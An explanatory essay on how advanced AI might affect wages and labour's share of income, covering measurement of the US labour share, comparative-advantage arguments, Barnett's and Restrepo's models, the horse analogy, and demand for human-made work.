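The American labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026), so it has since fallen by about 11 percentage points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share index fell by a further 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026), which would put the share at about 52.4% if the bureau has not revised the second-quarter level much.

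The Commerce Department's measure of labour's share was 49.6% in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half of national income. This measure is not comparable with the bureau's because it covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay. The bureau's covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP, and includes an estimate for the self-employed.

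That estimate requires a guess about how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for his work and how much is a return on his van and tools. The bureau assumes his labour earns the same hourly pay as that of employees in his sector, and counts the rest of his income as capital income. If employees earn $60,000 for the same hours and he makes $80,000, the bureau counts $20,000 as capital income, even if he earned it by being an unusually good plumber.

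Some economists doubt that labour's share has fallen. Imas told Patel about research that found no fall when the accounting was held constant, and said some people worry that the share's long stability was itself an accounting error. One important accounting change is that American statisticians have treated software as an investment since 1999 and research since 2013, and they revised earlier years to match. Suppose a firm has $100 left after paying for materials, buys $10 of software and pays its staff $60. Under the old method, which treats software as a running cost, like electricity, the firm's output is $90 and the labour share is 67%. If software is treated as an investment, like a machine, output is $100 and the share is 60%. So as firms spend more on software and research, the measured share falls further below what the old method would give.

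It is debatable whether this makes the decline an illusion. The firm owns the software and profits from it, but software goes out of date within a few years, so part of the income counted as capital's only pays for replacements. The accounting also explains a slow decline better than it explains a fall from 53.7% to 52.8% in one quarter, though the bureau often revises its quarterly figures.

Even if the decline in labour's share is real, it is poor evidence about AI. It began long before modern AI, and economists already had several explanations for it, including globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms.

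### What an average hides

A high labour share would not guarantee good pay for most people, because labour income includes film stars' fees as well as cleaners' wages. Suppose an economy's 1,000 workers earn £60,000 each, for a total of £60 million, or 60% of its £100 million output. Output then grows tenfold, to £1 billion, and the labour share stays at 60%. If ten entertainers now earn £57 million each, the other 990 workers share the remaining £30 million, or about £30,000 each. Most workers' pay has roughly halved, even though the average wage has risen tenfold.

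Trammell raises this possibility in his Forethought essay. If only a few top performers held the labour share up, everyone else's wages could keep shrinking relative to the economy, as they would in a standard model of full automation. Those wages could still rise in absolute terms. If output in the example had grown a hundredfold and the 990 workers still got 3% of it, they would have earned about £300,000 each.

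Median pay, the amount that half of workers earn more than and half earn less than, would reveal the problem in the example, but it leaves out people without jobs. If the lowest-paid half of workers lost their jobs, median pay would rise even though nobody had received a raise.

### Being needed

A train driver and a clerk who each earn £40,000 might look the same in wage statistics, but the driver has more bargaining power. If she and her colleagues strike, the trains stop. The clerk signs forms that software has already checked, because the law requires a human signature. He has little to bargain with, and a change in the law could end his job without anyone else noticing.

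The labour share is a poor measure of this kind of power. Workers get little more than half of American business output, but nearly all of it would stop if they all stayed at home. If they got only 5%, a general strike might hardly matter, or it might still stop everything if the remaining workers were the only people allowed to restart a power station.

Economic models mostly leave this out. Imas told Patel that neither his models nor Trammell's include any politics. Autor and Kausik offer a comparison with mineral-rich countries, which typically have low labour shares, great wealth inequality and a poor record of democratic freedom. A ruler who can live off oil has less need for a productive population or its consent to taxes. Their counterexample is Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public investment fund.

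Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, so its example is less encouraging for countries that would still have to build strong institutions after workers became less necessary. Pensioners also show that people can keep political influence without working, since in many democracies they defend their pensions very effectively. But they rely on votes, which protect them only while governments obey election results. No government has yet had to decide whether to obey them when it could manage without nearly all of its workers.

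## Comparative advantage and what sets wages when machines do everything better

Even if machines outdid people at every job, employers might still pay people to work. David Ricardo explained why in 1817. He showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently, as long as each concentrates on the goods it can make by giving up the least of other goods. This is the principle of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if her opportunity cost, the other work she gives up to do it, is lower than somebody else's.

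The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies comparative advantage to machines. He assumes that AI capacity is limited at any given moment because it depends on a finite supply of chips, so using it for one task means giving up another. Owners of AI will therefore use it where it adds the most value, and people will keep the tasks in which their opportunity cost is lowest, however much better the machines would be at them.

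When Smith republished the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that he considered well-paid work for everyone possible, not certain. His example is a quantity of computing that could do $1,000 worth of work as a doctor or $2,000 worth as an electrical engineer. A human doctor could do only $200 worth in the same appointment. The computer is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one produces $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human should see the patient. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes a similar case for radiologists, who could let software read scans and spend more time with patients and other clinicians.

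The first premise is true at present, at least of the best systems. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. The world has more than three billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so AI that is good but not the best may soon be much less scarce.

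### What a gardener's wage would buy

Suppose that in an hour an AI, with a robot where necessary, can make 100 medical diagnoses or tend 10 gardens, while a person can make one diagnosis or tend one garden. In the time a machine takes to tend a garden, it could make ten diagnoses, whereas a person could make only one. People therefore garden, and machines do the diagnoses and any remaining gardening.

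No customer will pay a person more for an hour's gardening than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, which is a tenth of the price of an AI-hour. The table shows how this maximum hourly wage changes as AI gets cheaper.

| | AI-hour costs $20 | AI-hour costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a diagnosis | 20 cents | 1 cent |
| Price of a tended garden | $2 | 10 cents |
| Most a person can earn in an hour | $2 | 10 cents |
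| What that wage buys | 1 garden or 10 diagnoses | 1 garden or 10 diagnoses |

The money wage falls by 95%, but it buys as much as before because the prices of gardens and diagnoses have fallen too. The gardener is better off than she was before the machines, when an hour's work bought one garden or one diagnosis. A doctor might not be better off. If doctors used to earn 20 times as much as gardeners because few people could diagnose illness, they lose that premium.

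Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the fall from $20 to $1 would take about 14 months. Readers often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap AI will get. He replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and so raises the opportunity cost of using it for minor tasks. The example supports a weaker claim, that cheaper AI alone doesn't reduce the gardener's real wage, because that wage doesn't depend on the price of an AI-hour. More machines of the same kind don't raise it either.

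Her wage rises if the machines get better at diagnosis. If an AI-hour yielded 1,000 diagnoses or still only 10 gardens, an hour of her gardening would buy 100 diagnoses. If it yielded only 1.1 diagnoses or one garden, she would be almost no better off than before the machines. This is one reason to accept the claim in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

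The gardener may also earn less than the ceiling. If there are so many human gardeners that machines do no gardening, competition among them can push the price of a garden below what a machine would charge. She would not accept less than the price of one diagnosis for an hour's work, since she could do diagnoses instead. Her hourly pay therefore lies between the price of one diagnosis and the price of ten, and comparative advantage alone does not determine where in that range it falls.

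### When machines and people need the same land

So far the machines have competed with the gardener for work but not for anything she needs to live on. If she works eight hours a day, her daily wage is worth at most 0.8 of an AI-hour. Suppose the land that grows her food could instead hold solar panels and computers that yield two AI-hours a day after equipment costs. A landowner would then want at least that much in daily rent from anyone who grows food there, which is more than the gardener's whole wage. She would still have a comparative advantage in gardening, and a day's pay would still buy 80 diagnoses, but it would not buy enough to eat.

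Landowners can make this switch only if there are enough chips to fill the land. Smith therefore distinguishes constraints that affect only AI, such as the supply of chips, from those that also affect people, such as energy. While chips are the main constraint, extra land or energy can't produce much more AI, so people don't have to outbid machines for either. He thinks chips may remain the main constraint, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But in his 2026 clarification, he also calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. In the example, such a law would keep the gardener's food affordable, but there would be fewer machines and fewer diagnoses.

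The researcher Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general case with a standard production function:

*Y* = *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>*W*<sup>*c*</sup>

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other input that investment cannot increase. The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling every input doubles output. Barnett assumes AGI that can replace people in all work, including physical work and any new tasks, and counts it as extra labour. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is *aY*/*L*.

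With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would cut the wage by 84%. If capital also grew a hundredfold, the wage would fall by 37%, entirely because land had not grown. Technology would then have to improve by 58% to restore the original wage.

Barnett thinks wages could fall soon if AGI spreads faster than the factories and roads it works with, but that faster innovation could instead raise them for many years. He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology must eventually reach physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more machines on the same land would push wages down, as more people did before the Industrial Revolution.

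If all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because starvation shrinks the workforce and the remaining workers earn more. AGI removes this limit if a machine can do a person's work on less energy than the person needs, because the supply of labour then keeps growing even after human wages fall below subsistence. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

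These odds are guesses, as he says, and they are about wages rather than welfare. In a later essay, *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer even as wages collapse, because they will have income from investments and government payments.

### The replies to Barnett

In *What about the horses*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) objects that Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. By Tabarrok's definition, a machine is a perfect substitute only if it replaces the same number of people in every task. In the garden example, a machine replaces 100 people in diagnosis but 10 in gardening, so both sides gain if machines specialise in diagnosis and people in gardening. Even workers with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of just under two.

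Imperfect substitution explains why the gardener gets ten diagnoses an hour instead of one. It doesn't solve her problem with food, because the landowner outbid her even though the machines were already imperfect substitutes. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and still earn less if the goods they can make become cheap enough. One commenter on his essay adds that comparative advantage usually assumes a fixed number of workers, but a firm might start a new AI worker in 20 minutes, while raising a human one takes about 20 years.

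Tabarrok's better argument is that technological progress has raised wages for two centuries while the number of workers grew enormously. Barnett agrees that this could continue after AGI. They disagree about whether technological progress will outpace the growing scarcity of land and energy, and for how long, and the theory of comparative advantage can't resolve that disagreement.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell asks more generally when full automation lowers wages. He points out that if doubling all the labour and capital in an economy doubles its output, adding robots is like adding people. Doubling both the number of workers and their equipment leaves each worker's pay unchanged. Adding perfect substitutes for workers reliably lowers pay only if something such as land limits output. He thinks this effect is weak today because natural resources receive a small share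 of income.

The arithmetic above supports him, since a hundredfold expansion on fixed land cut wages by only 37%. But Barnett's function keeps land's share of income constant. If machines cannot easily operate with less land, land's share would rise as it became scarcer, and wages would fall further.

Trammell identifies another danger to wages, which does not depend on land being scarce. Investors can buy tools that help people work or machines that work alone, and as the machines improve, they may stop buying the tools. In his model, if capital and labour have equal weight in the part of the economy that employs people, doubling the productivity of the machines halves the wage unless the tools or the workers improve too. The gardener in the example could earn less because buying her a mower no longer seemed worthwhile to investors.

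*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a similar model in its comments to estimate how fast technology that helps people would have to improve to keep wages level. If labour has the usual weight of about two thirds in the human part of the economy, this technology has to advance at a third of the rate of technology that works without people. For example, it would have to advance at 4% a year if technology that works without people advanced at 12%. Better machines could therefore raise or lower wages depending on where the improvements occur, even in an economy with plenty of land.

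### What happened to horses

People who expect wages to fall below subsistence often point out that this has already happened to horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee trace the comparison to the economist Wassily Leontief in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, despite the spread of railways, but fell to three million by 1960.

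New technology seemed to be good for horses until the internal combustion engine. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that 29 daily coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one by 1833, after the railway opened. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. A forecaster in 1900 could have cited this growth as proof that machines create work for horses. The internal combustion engine was different because cars, lorries and tractors eventually did nearly everything horses did.

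Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. The same essay imagines a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles of goods a day, and a horse that can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If those ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes, in a passage quoted on the web page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, that there was always a wage at which England's horses could have stayed in work, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

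Cheaper feed was not enough to keep horses in work. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse also needed a stable and somebody's time, which tractors did not make cheaper. For people, housing might be what stays expensive. Even if food were almost free, a worker could be unable to afford to live near any employer.

People have several advantages that horses lacked, some of which concern productivity. Tabarrok notes that a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't, so new technology made the farmer more productive and the horse redundant. People can also move into jobs that did not exist before. These advantages are large, but they would matter much less against AGI as Barnett defines it, because it could also use the tools and learn the new jobs.

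Other human advantages do not depend on productivity. A horse's earnings belonged to its owner, who had little reason to keep it once it earned less than its upkeep. People own their labour and can also own machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can vote for a share of the proceeds and can revolt if they don't get one. Ownership and votes could pay for the gardener's food, though they would not raise her wage. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee also cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of the wealth.

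Customers may also want a service because a person provides it, as racegoers still want horses, and that would support wages directly. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) argues that demand for human labour reaches zero only if no spending anywhere pays for human work at any stage of production. Even if AI did all the work behind 85% of spending, labour would still get at least 4.5% of income if human work accounted for at least 30% of the other 15%.

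That is a good argument against a fall to zero, but even horses did not fall to zero, since there were still three million in 1960. Whether 4.5% would be enough depends on how much output had grown, as with any fall in labour's share.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies where wages settle when compute can do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can replicate what a person does in any task, and that total compute grows without limit.

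Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is "supplementary" ("accessory" in an earlier draft), which means output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit of it stay bounded. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

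His first result is that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If machines did only diagnosis and left gardening to people, the number of diagnoses would keep growing while the number of gardens stayed the same. If both are bottlenecks, gardens would become so valuable that owners of compute would start using it for gardening as well. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which requires only one side to specialise completely. People can still do so, while machines, the much larger side, produce both and set the prices.

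Once machines do some of all the bottleneck work, an hour of human labour is worth the compute it saves. With one kind of worker and no supplementary work, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

where *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* is the hours people work, *c* is the compute needed to replace an hour of human work, and *A* is the output that each unit of compute produces. If workers can do several tasks, *c* refers to the task that takes the most compute, because that is where their work saves most. In the example, replacing a person takes a hundredth of an AI-hour in diagnosis and a tenth in gardening, so *c* is a tenth.

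Before AGI, more compute was of limited use without people to do the tasks it could not do. After AGI, total output is the sum of what compute and labour each produce. An extra AI-hour adds *A* to output however many people work, and an extra hour of human work adds *Ac*, so the wage is *Ac*. Both amounts stay the same as compute grows.

Suppose an economy has 4,000 AI-hours and 10,000 human hours, and the human hours produce as much as 1,000 AI-hours. Labour then gets 20% of income. If compute grows to 99,000 AI-hours, output rises 20-fold and labour's share falls to 1%, but hourly pay doesn't change. The share tends towards zero as compute grows because the compute needed to replace all human workers is finite.

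Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second and a human brain's at between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>, so eight billion brains together have between 80,000 and eight million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match that of all human brains in 12 to 17 years, but machines may need much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

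Supplementary work adds a separate, bounded term to output. People may do all the work in some supplementary jobs, but Restrepo shows that these jobs pay less than *Ac*, because otherwise owners of compute would automate them. Suppose the people in the example wanted only a limited number of gardens, and human gardeners could tend them all. With so many gardeners available, automating gardening would not be worthwhile, so a job that is never automated could still be badly paid.

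Restrepo also proves that total wages in this economy are at least as high as they were before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market employers have to pay them at least that much as a group. The proof fails if workers need land or another finite input, because they would have to bid for it against firms that use the machines. Restrepo notes that wages and rents combined would still rise, which would help workers who own land, and he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

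The wage stays constant only because technology is constant. In a version Restrepo adds, AI also does scientific research, and output is *Y* = *ZA*((1 − *λ*)*Q* + *cH*), where *Z* is the level of technology and *λ* is the fraction of compute used for science. The growth rate of technology is that of compute divided by *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and *β* is 2, technology grows by 5% and output by 15%. The wage is now *ZAc*, so it also grows by 5% a year, although labour's share still tends to zero.

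Workers do much better in this version than with a constant wage, but it depends on technology improving forever, which Barnett denies will happen. The table lists the assumptions each of Restrepo's results requires.

| Result | Main assumptions | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do some of all bottleneck work | Compute can do every task at a finite cost, and keeps growing | An essential task that only people can do could make them scarce and very well paid |
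| Output is linear in compute and labour | Doubling all inputs doubles output, and nothing else is scarce | On fixed land, each extra machine would add less than the last |
| Pay equals the value of the compute saved | Competitive markets, and buyers who care only about the work | Buyers might pay extra for a person, or powerful employers might pay less |
| The labour share tends to zero | Compute grows without limit while the compute needed to replace all workers does not | The share would settle above zero if compute stopped growing |
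| Total wages do not fall below their old level | Compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs | Machines could outbid workers for land or energy |
| Wages stop growing | Technology stays the same | Research by AI could keep raising them |

On the third assumption, Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, for instance by giving a patient a tireless team of the world's best therapists. That may be true of treatment, but it is less convincing for a customer who simply wants to deal with a person.

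### When hiring people costs more than it saves

These models also assume that a firm can add an hour of human work without using any machine time to manage it. In the garden example, a person who works for an hour saves six minutes of machine time. If a machine spends three minutes giving her instructions and checking the result, her highest possible wage is halved. If it spends six, nobody will hire her at any wage. If machines could tend 1,000 gardens an hour, her hour of work would save only 3.6 seconds of machine time, and managing her would have to take less than that for anyone to hire her.

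Firms could reduce this machine time by giving people work in large batches. Six minutes would hardly matter if it covered a 40-hour week, in which the gardener saves four AI-hours. But this works only for jobs that people can do for long stretches without coordinating with anyone.

Errors can be just as wasteful. If a human gardener has a one in 20 chance of doing damage that takes two AI-hours to repair, the expected loss is a tenth of an AI-hour per garden, which again cancels everything she saves. Mistakes matter even more in a chain of steps that all have to go right. A process with 100 steps, each 99.9% reliable, succeeds about 90% of the time. Giving one of those steps to a person who is 95% reliable reduces this to 86%.

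The same reasoning favours people where machines make the costly mistakes. *You are not a horse* lists surgery, aviation and structural engineering as fields where human supervision may be worth paying for even if AI becomes very cheap. Suppose an AI gets one diagnosis in 1,000 wrong, at an average cost of $10,000, and a doctor who checks ten diagnoses an hour catches half the errors. She saves $50 an hour on average. If the AI's error rate falls to one in 100,000, she saves 50 cents an hour.

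Human slowness is harder to overcome when most of a person's colleagues are machines. A commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that horses may have become less productive as towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed places to tie up a horse. Offices could change similarly. A manager who used to settle a question by walking down the corridor might have to read ten thousand messages that AI systems exchanged overnight, and by the time she finished, the systems would be working on something else.

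## Whether people will keep paying for human work

Some customers care whether a person does the work, unlike a farmer who wants a field ploughed and does not mind whether a horse or a tractor does it. People still buy concert tickets to hear a great pianist, though they can listen to a recording at home for almost nothing. Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having supplied them. If customers want enough of these, people could earn a living even if machines could do the same work better.

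Imas uses a wider category, the relational sector, which includes any product whose value comes partly from a person's involvement, even if machines do most of the work. He told Patel that people think too much about ballerinas and should think about doctors. A doctor fills in insurance forms, rings drug companies and talks to patients. If machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis, and patients would pay extra to hear it from a person, the doctor's job would belong to the relational sector.

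Imas's *What will be scarce?* also counts much of teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and local services as work that customers want a person to do. Imas notes that fields like these employ nearly 50 million Americans, almost a third of the workforce. But that figure is weak evidence of how much customers prefer a person to a machine. Hospitals, for example, employ nurses today mainly because no machine can do the job.

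Even patients who want a human doctor may want one only briefly. If a doctor now spends 30 minutes on each patient, including five explaining the diagnosis, a doctor who only explained diagnoses could see six times as many patients. As many doctors as before would have work only if patients wanted six times as many conversations, or much longer ones.

### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind imagines machines that do every economically useful task better than people, and describes three limits on how much work the machines would take over. "General equilibrium limits" come from comparative advantage, which would leave people some tasks, though perhaps at wages too low to live on. "Preference limits" and "moral limits" exist because people care about how a task is done as well as its result. These two limits could protect some jobs even if machines were free.

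Preference limits come from people's taste for work done by humans. Visitors admire the Sistine Chapel partly because a human painted it. Computers have outplayed the best human chess players for decades, but chess has become more popular, partly because spectators enjoy watching people push against their own limits. A dying patient may want somebody to feel for him, and Susskind argues that existing software can recognise distress but cannot share it. He also warns professionals not to confuse what customers want with how they have always got it. An accountant may believe that her clients value meeting her, when many only want a correct tax return and would happily use software.

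Moral limits apply where people believe a human ought to do the task. A defendant might prefer a machine judge because it gives shorter sentences, while everyone else insists that only a person should send someone to prison.

Both kinds of limit could weaken as machines improve. Few people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much more accurate machines became, and Susskind thinks we may even come to value some works of art because an AI made them. A moral limit is secure only if people would keep to it regardless of the results. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions well would have to reconsider if machines explained theirs better. Moral limits also may not protect many jobs, since a country could require a human judge for every prison sentence and need only a few thousand judges.

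### How a mild taste for human work could dominate spending

The taste for human work could be weak and still keep labour's share of income high, as Trammell shows in his Forethought essay. He describes a consumer's satisfaction with the formula

*u* = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>)

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes, *L* is the amount of human work she consumes, and *e* is about 2.718. Each bracket starts at zero and rises towards one, with each extra unit consumed adding less than the last. Machine-made goods can therefore give her up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work at most one. She could live very well without any human work, and she never values an extra unit of it very highly.

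How much she will pay for something depends on how much satisfaction one more unit would add. For machine goods this is 10*e*<sup>−*K*</sup>, which falls quickly as they become plentiful. For human work it is *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, and *L* can't keep growing because each person has only so many working hours. If *L* stays at 1, one more unit of human work always adds about 0.37. Her spending on each is proportional to its quantity multiplied by the satisfaction from one more unit.

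| Machine goods per person (*K*) | Satisfaction from one more unit of machine goods | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 29% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 99% |

At first, labour's share falls as machine goods become more plentiful, because people still badly want more of them. Once *K* passes 1, each doubling of machine goods cuts the value of another unit by more than half, so people spend a smaller share of their money on them. When *K* is 10, our consumer gets 6% of her satisfaction from human work but spends 99% of her money on it. Water is cheap for the same reason. Although we need it to live, we have so much that few of us would pay much for another glass.

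The same result holds with other numbers, whenever the satisfaction that machine goods can provide has an upper limit and human work stays scarce. The result also means that a long decline in labour's share, such as America's since 2001, would not rule out a later rise.

Human work is also a luxury in this model. If the average person consumes five units of machine goods and one of human work, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human work. As a person's budget grows, the share they spend on human work rises toward five sixths.

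Imas sees a similar pattern in economic history, citing research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri which found that rising incomes explain most of the shift in spending from farming to manufacturing and then to services. As AI makes people richer, he expects spending to shift towards care, teaching and hospitality in the same way. These services also become relatively more expensive as machines make other things cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually treat it as a problem for anyone paying school or hospital bills, but Imas points out that it would help keep people in work.

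Standard growth models tend to leave out this possibility. According to Trammell, they usually combine everything an economy makes into a single "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. Labour then keeps its share of income only if people remain essential for making machines as well as consumer goods and services. But few people who insist on a human pianist care whether a person built the robot that built the concert hall. The models also commonly assume that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions, which rules out luxuries.

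### Why labour's share could fall anyway

Despite his own formula, Trammell expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero in the long run. He thinks people's preference for human work will probably slow the fall but not reverse it.

In the formula, human work is the only thing that stays scarce. Minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths and patented products could also stay scarce, and any of them might absorb the money people no longer need to spend on machine-made goods. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. These figures don't show which will grow, but singers have no obvious advantage over mine owners in attracting the freed-up spending.

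People may also never have enough of the things they use to defeat one another. If two companies in a lawsuit each double the work their AI lawyers do, neither gains an advantage, but neither can safely do less. When only a side's share of the total effort matters, doubling the supply of legal work halves what each side will pay for another unit, so litigation takes the same fraction of spending. That fraction could shrink if the evidence decides most cases once both sides are well represented. The fraction spent on war could grow if larger forces reduce the role of luck and the bigger spender nearly always wins. In principle, a single contest that machines fought without human help could take up most of an economy.

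Some people might not tire of other things that machines can provide. Trammell imagines a utilitarian who would keep paying to create more happy artificial minds after satisfying all her own wishes. Others might want more years of life, or just more wealth than their rivals. Those who wanted more wealth than their rivals would tend to reinvest while other people spent, so they would own a growing share of everything. Most people's love of live music would then have little effect on total spending.

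New products are central to Trammell's forecast, as in his story of the Mongolian economist who expected everyone to spend their money on singers. He represents them by changing the formula to

*u* = *N*(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*/*N*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>)

where *N* rises as people or machines invent new goods. With *L* still at 1, labour's share is 9% when *K* and *N* are both 10. If machines then make ten times as much but invent nothing, labour's share rises to 99%. If *N* also grows tenfold, labour's share falls to 1%. So it matters a great deal whether machines are better at making more of what we already have or at inventing things we don't have yet.

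Trammell compares human workers to Coca-Cola. Nobody else can sell the original drink, and the company can keep it as scarce as it likes. Yet its share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth because other companies invented alternatives. Human workers have so far been much harder to replace than a soft drink because nothing else had minds and hands like theirs. Once machines match those abilities, only being human will set people apart, and Trammell suspects that this will give them little protection from competition.

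Recent American history gives him some support. Hubmer, another economist he cites, found that at any given time richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive products. Machinery has also become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Both facts should have raised labour's share of income, but it fell, which Hubmer attributes to new technology continually creating more uses for capital.

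Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, but he expects human work to remain a substantial part of the economy. He cites today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes, hand-prepared food and art by particular artists. Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human services ever since the Dark Ages. By his estimate, people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, but they spend almost nothing on performers. Imas answered that medieval lords, unlike today's billionaires, could not choose between handmade goods and a huge range of machine-made ones, and that performers are only a small part of the relational sector.

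Imas is right that performers are too narrow a test. His point about billionaires is less persuasive, because billionaires can't yet buy whatever AI will invent, or a robot that cooks as well as their chefs.

### When customers run out of time

Human services also use up the customer's time, which even a very rich person cannot buy much more of. In Trammell's first formula a concert costs only the price of the ticket. A second formula, also from his Forethought essay, includes the evening:

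*u* = (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + *L*

*L* is now the fraction of her time that the consumer spends on human services, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer instead. Her satisfaction would be 1 if she spent all her time on human services and *N*(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) if she spent none, so she avoids human services whenever the second number is above 1. When *K* is 5, the term in brackets is 0.993. If *N* is 0.9, her satisfaction from machines alone would be 0.89, so she spends all her time on human services. If *N* rises to 1.1, it would be 1.09, and she spends no time on human services even if they are free.

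The switch is abrupt because the formula leaves out boredom and the pleasure of variety, and real customers would switch more gradually. The formula still shows why cutting prices might not save a human service. Trammell thinks many people already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver, and that rich people who feel this way wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free. Other limits work the same way. A diner can eat only one dinner, so choosing a meal cooked by a person means giving up one that a machine might have made tastier and healthier.

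Time also limits how many jobs one-to-one services can provide. An hour of private tutoring takes an hour of the pupil's time as well as an hour of the tutor's. If everybody worked 30 hours a week in jobs of this kind, they would also have to spend an average of 30 hours a week as customers. Teaching a class of 20 takes up 20 hours of pupils' time for every hour of paid work. Handmade goods avoid this problem, since a carpenter might spend 40 hours making a table without taking up any of the buyer's time, but people have limited room for such goods in their homes.

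### What people pay for in experiments

Researchers can test whether buyers value human work by changing only what they believe about who made a product. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for physical art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had been involved, and they also varied whether it was the only copy or one of many. Imas told Patel that the bids involved real money and that the larger edition had 500 copies.

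A human-made print was worth 44% more as the only copy than as one of 500, while an AI-made print was worth 21% more. For example, if prints from the edition of 500 sold for £50 when human-made and £40 when AI-made, the only copies would sell for £72 and about £48 respectively. The premium for human work would therefore fall from about £24 for a single copy to £10 for one of 500. On the podcast, Imas made the stronger claim that the number of copies did not affect the value of the AI prints at all, whereas his essay gives the 21% figure.

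Imas thinks that a unique print gives the buyer a sense of connection with the artist, whereas people assume that AI can always make another. But some of the effect may come from wanting what others can't have. *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2020) proposed that people value a thing more when others want it and can't get it. In its experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some randomly chosen participants would have no chance to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. A taste for exclusivity would help human workers only as long as their work was the scarce thing people wanted, and people might want other scarce things instead, such as seaside villas.

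If copying destroys much of the premium on human work, one famous artist can't satisfy everybody by selling copies, which leaves room for others to earn a living. But the result on copies also suggests that a human maker adds less value to things people buy in large numbers, such as mugs and phone cases.

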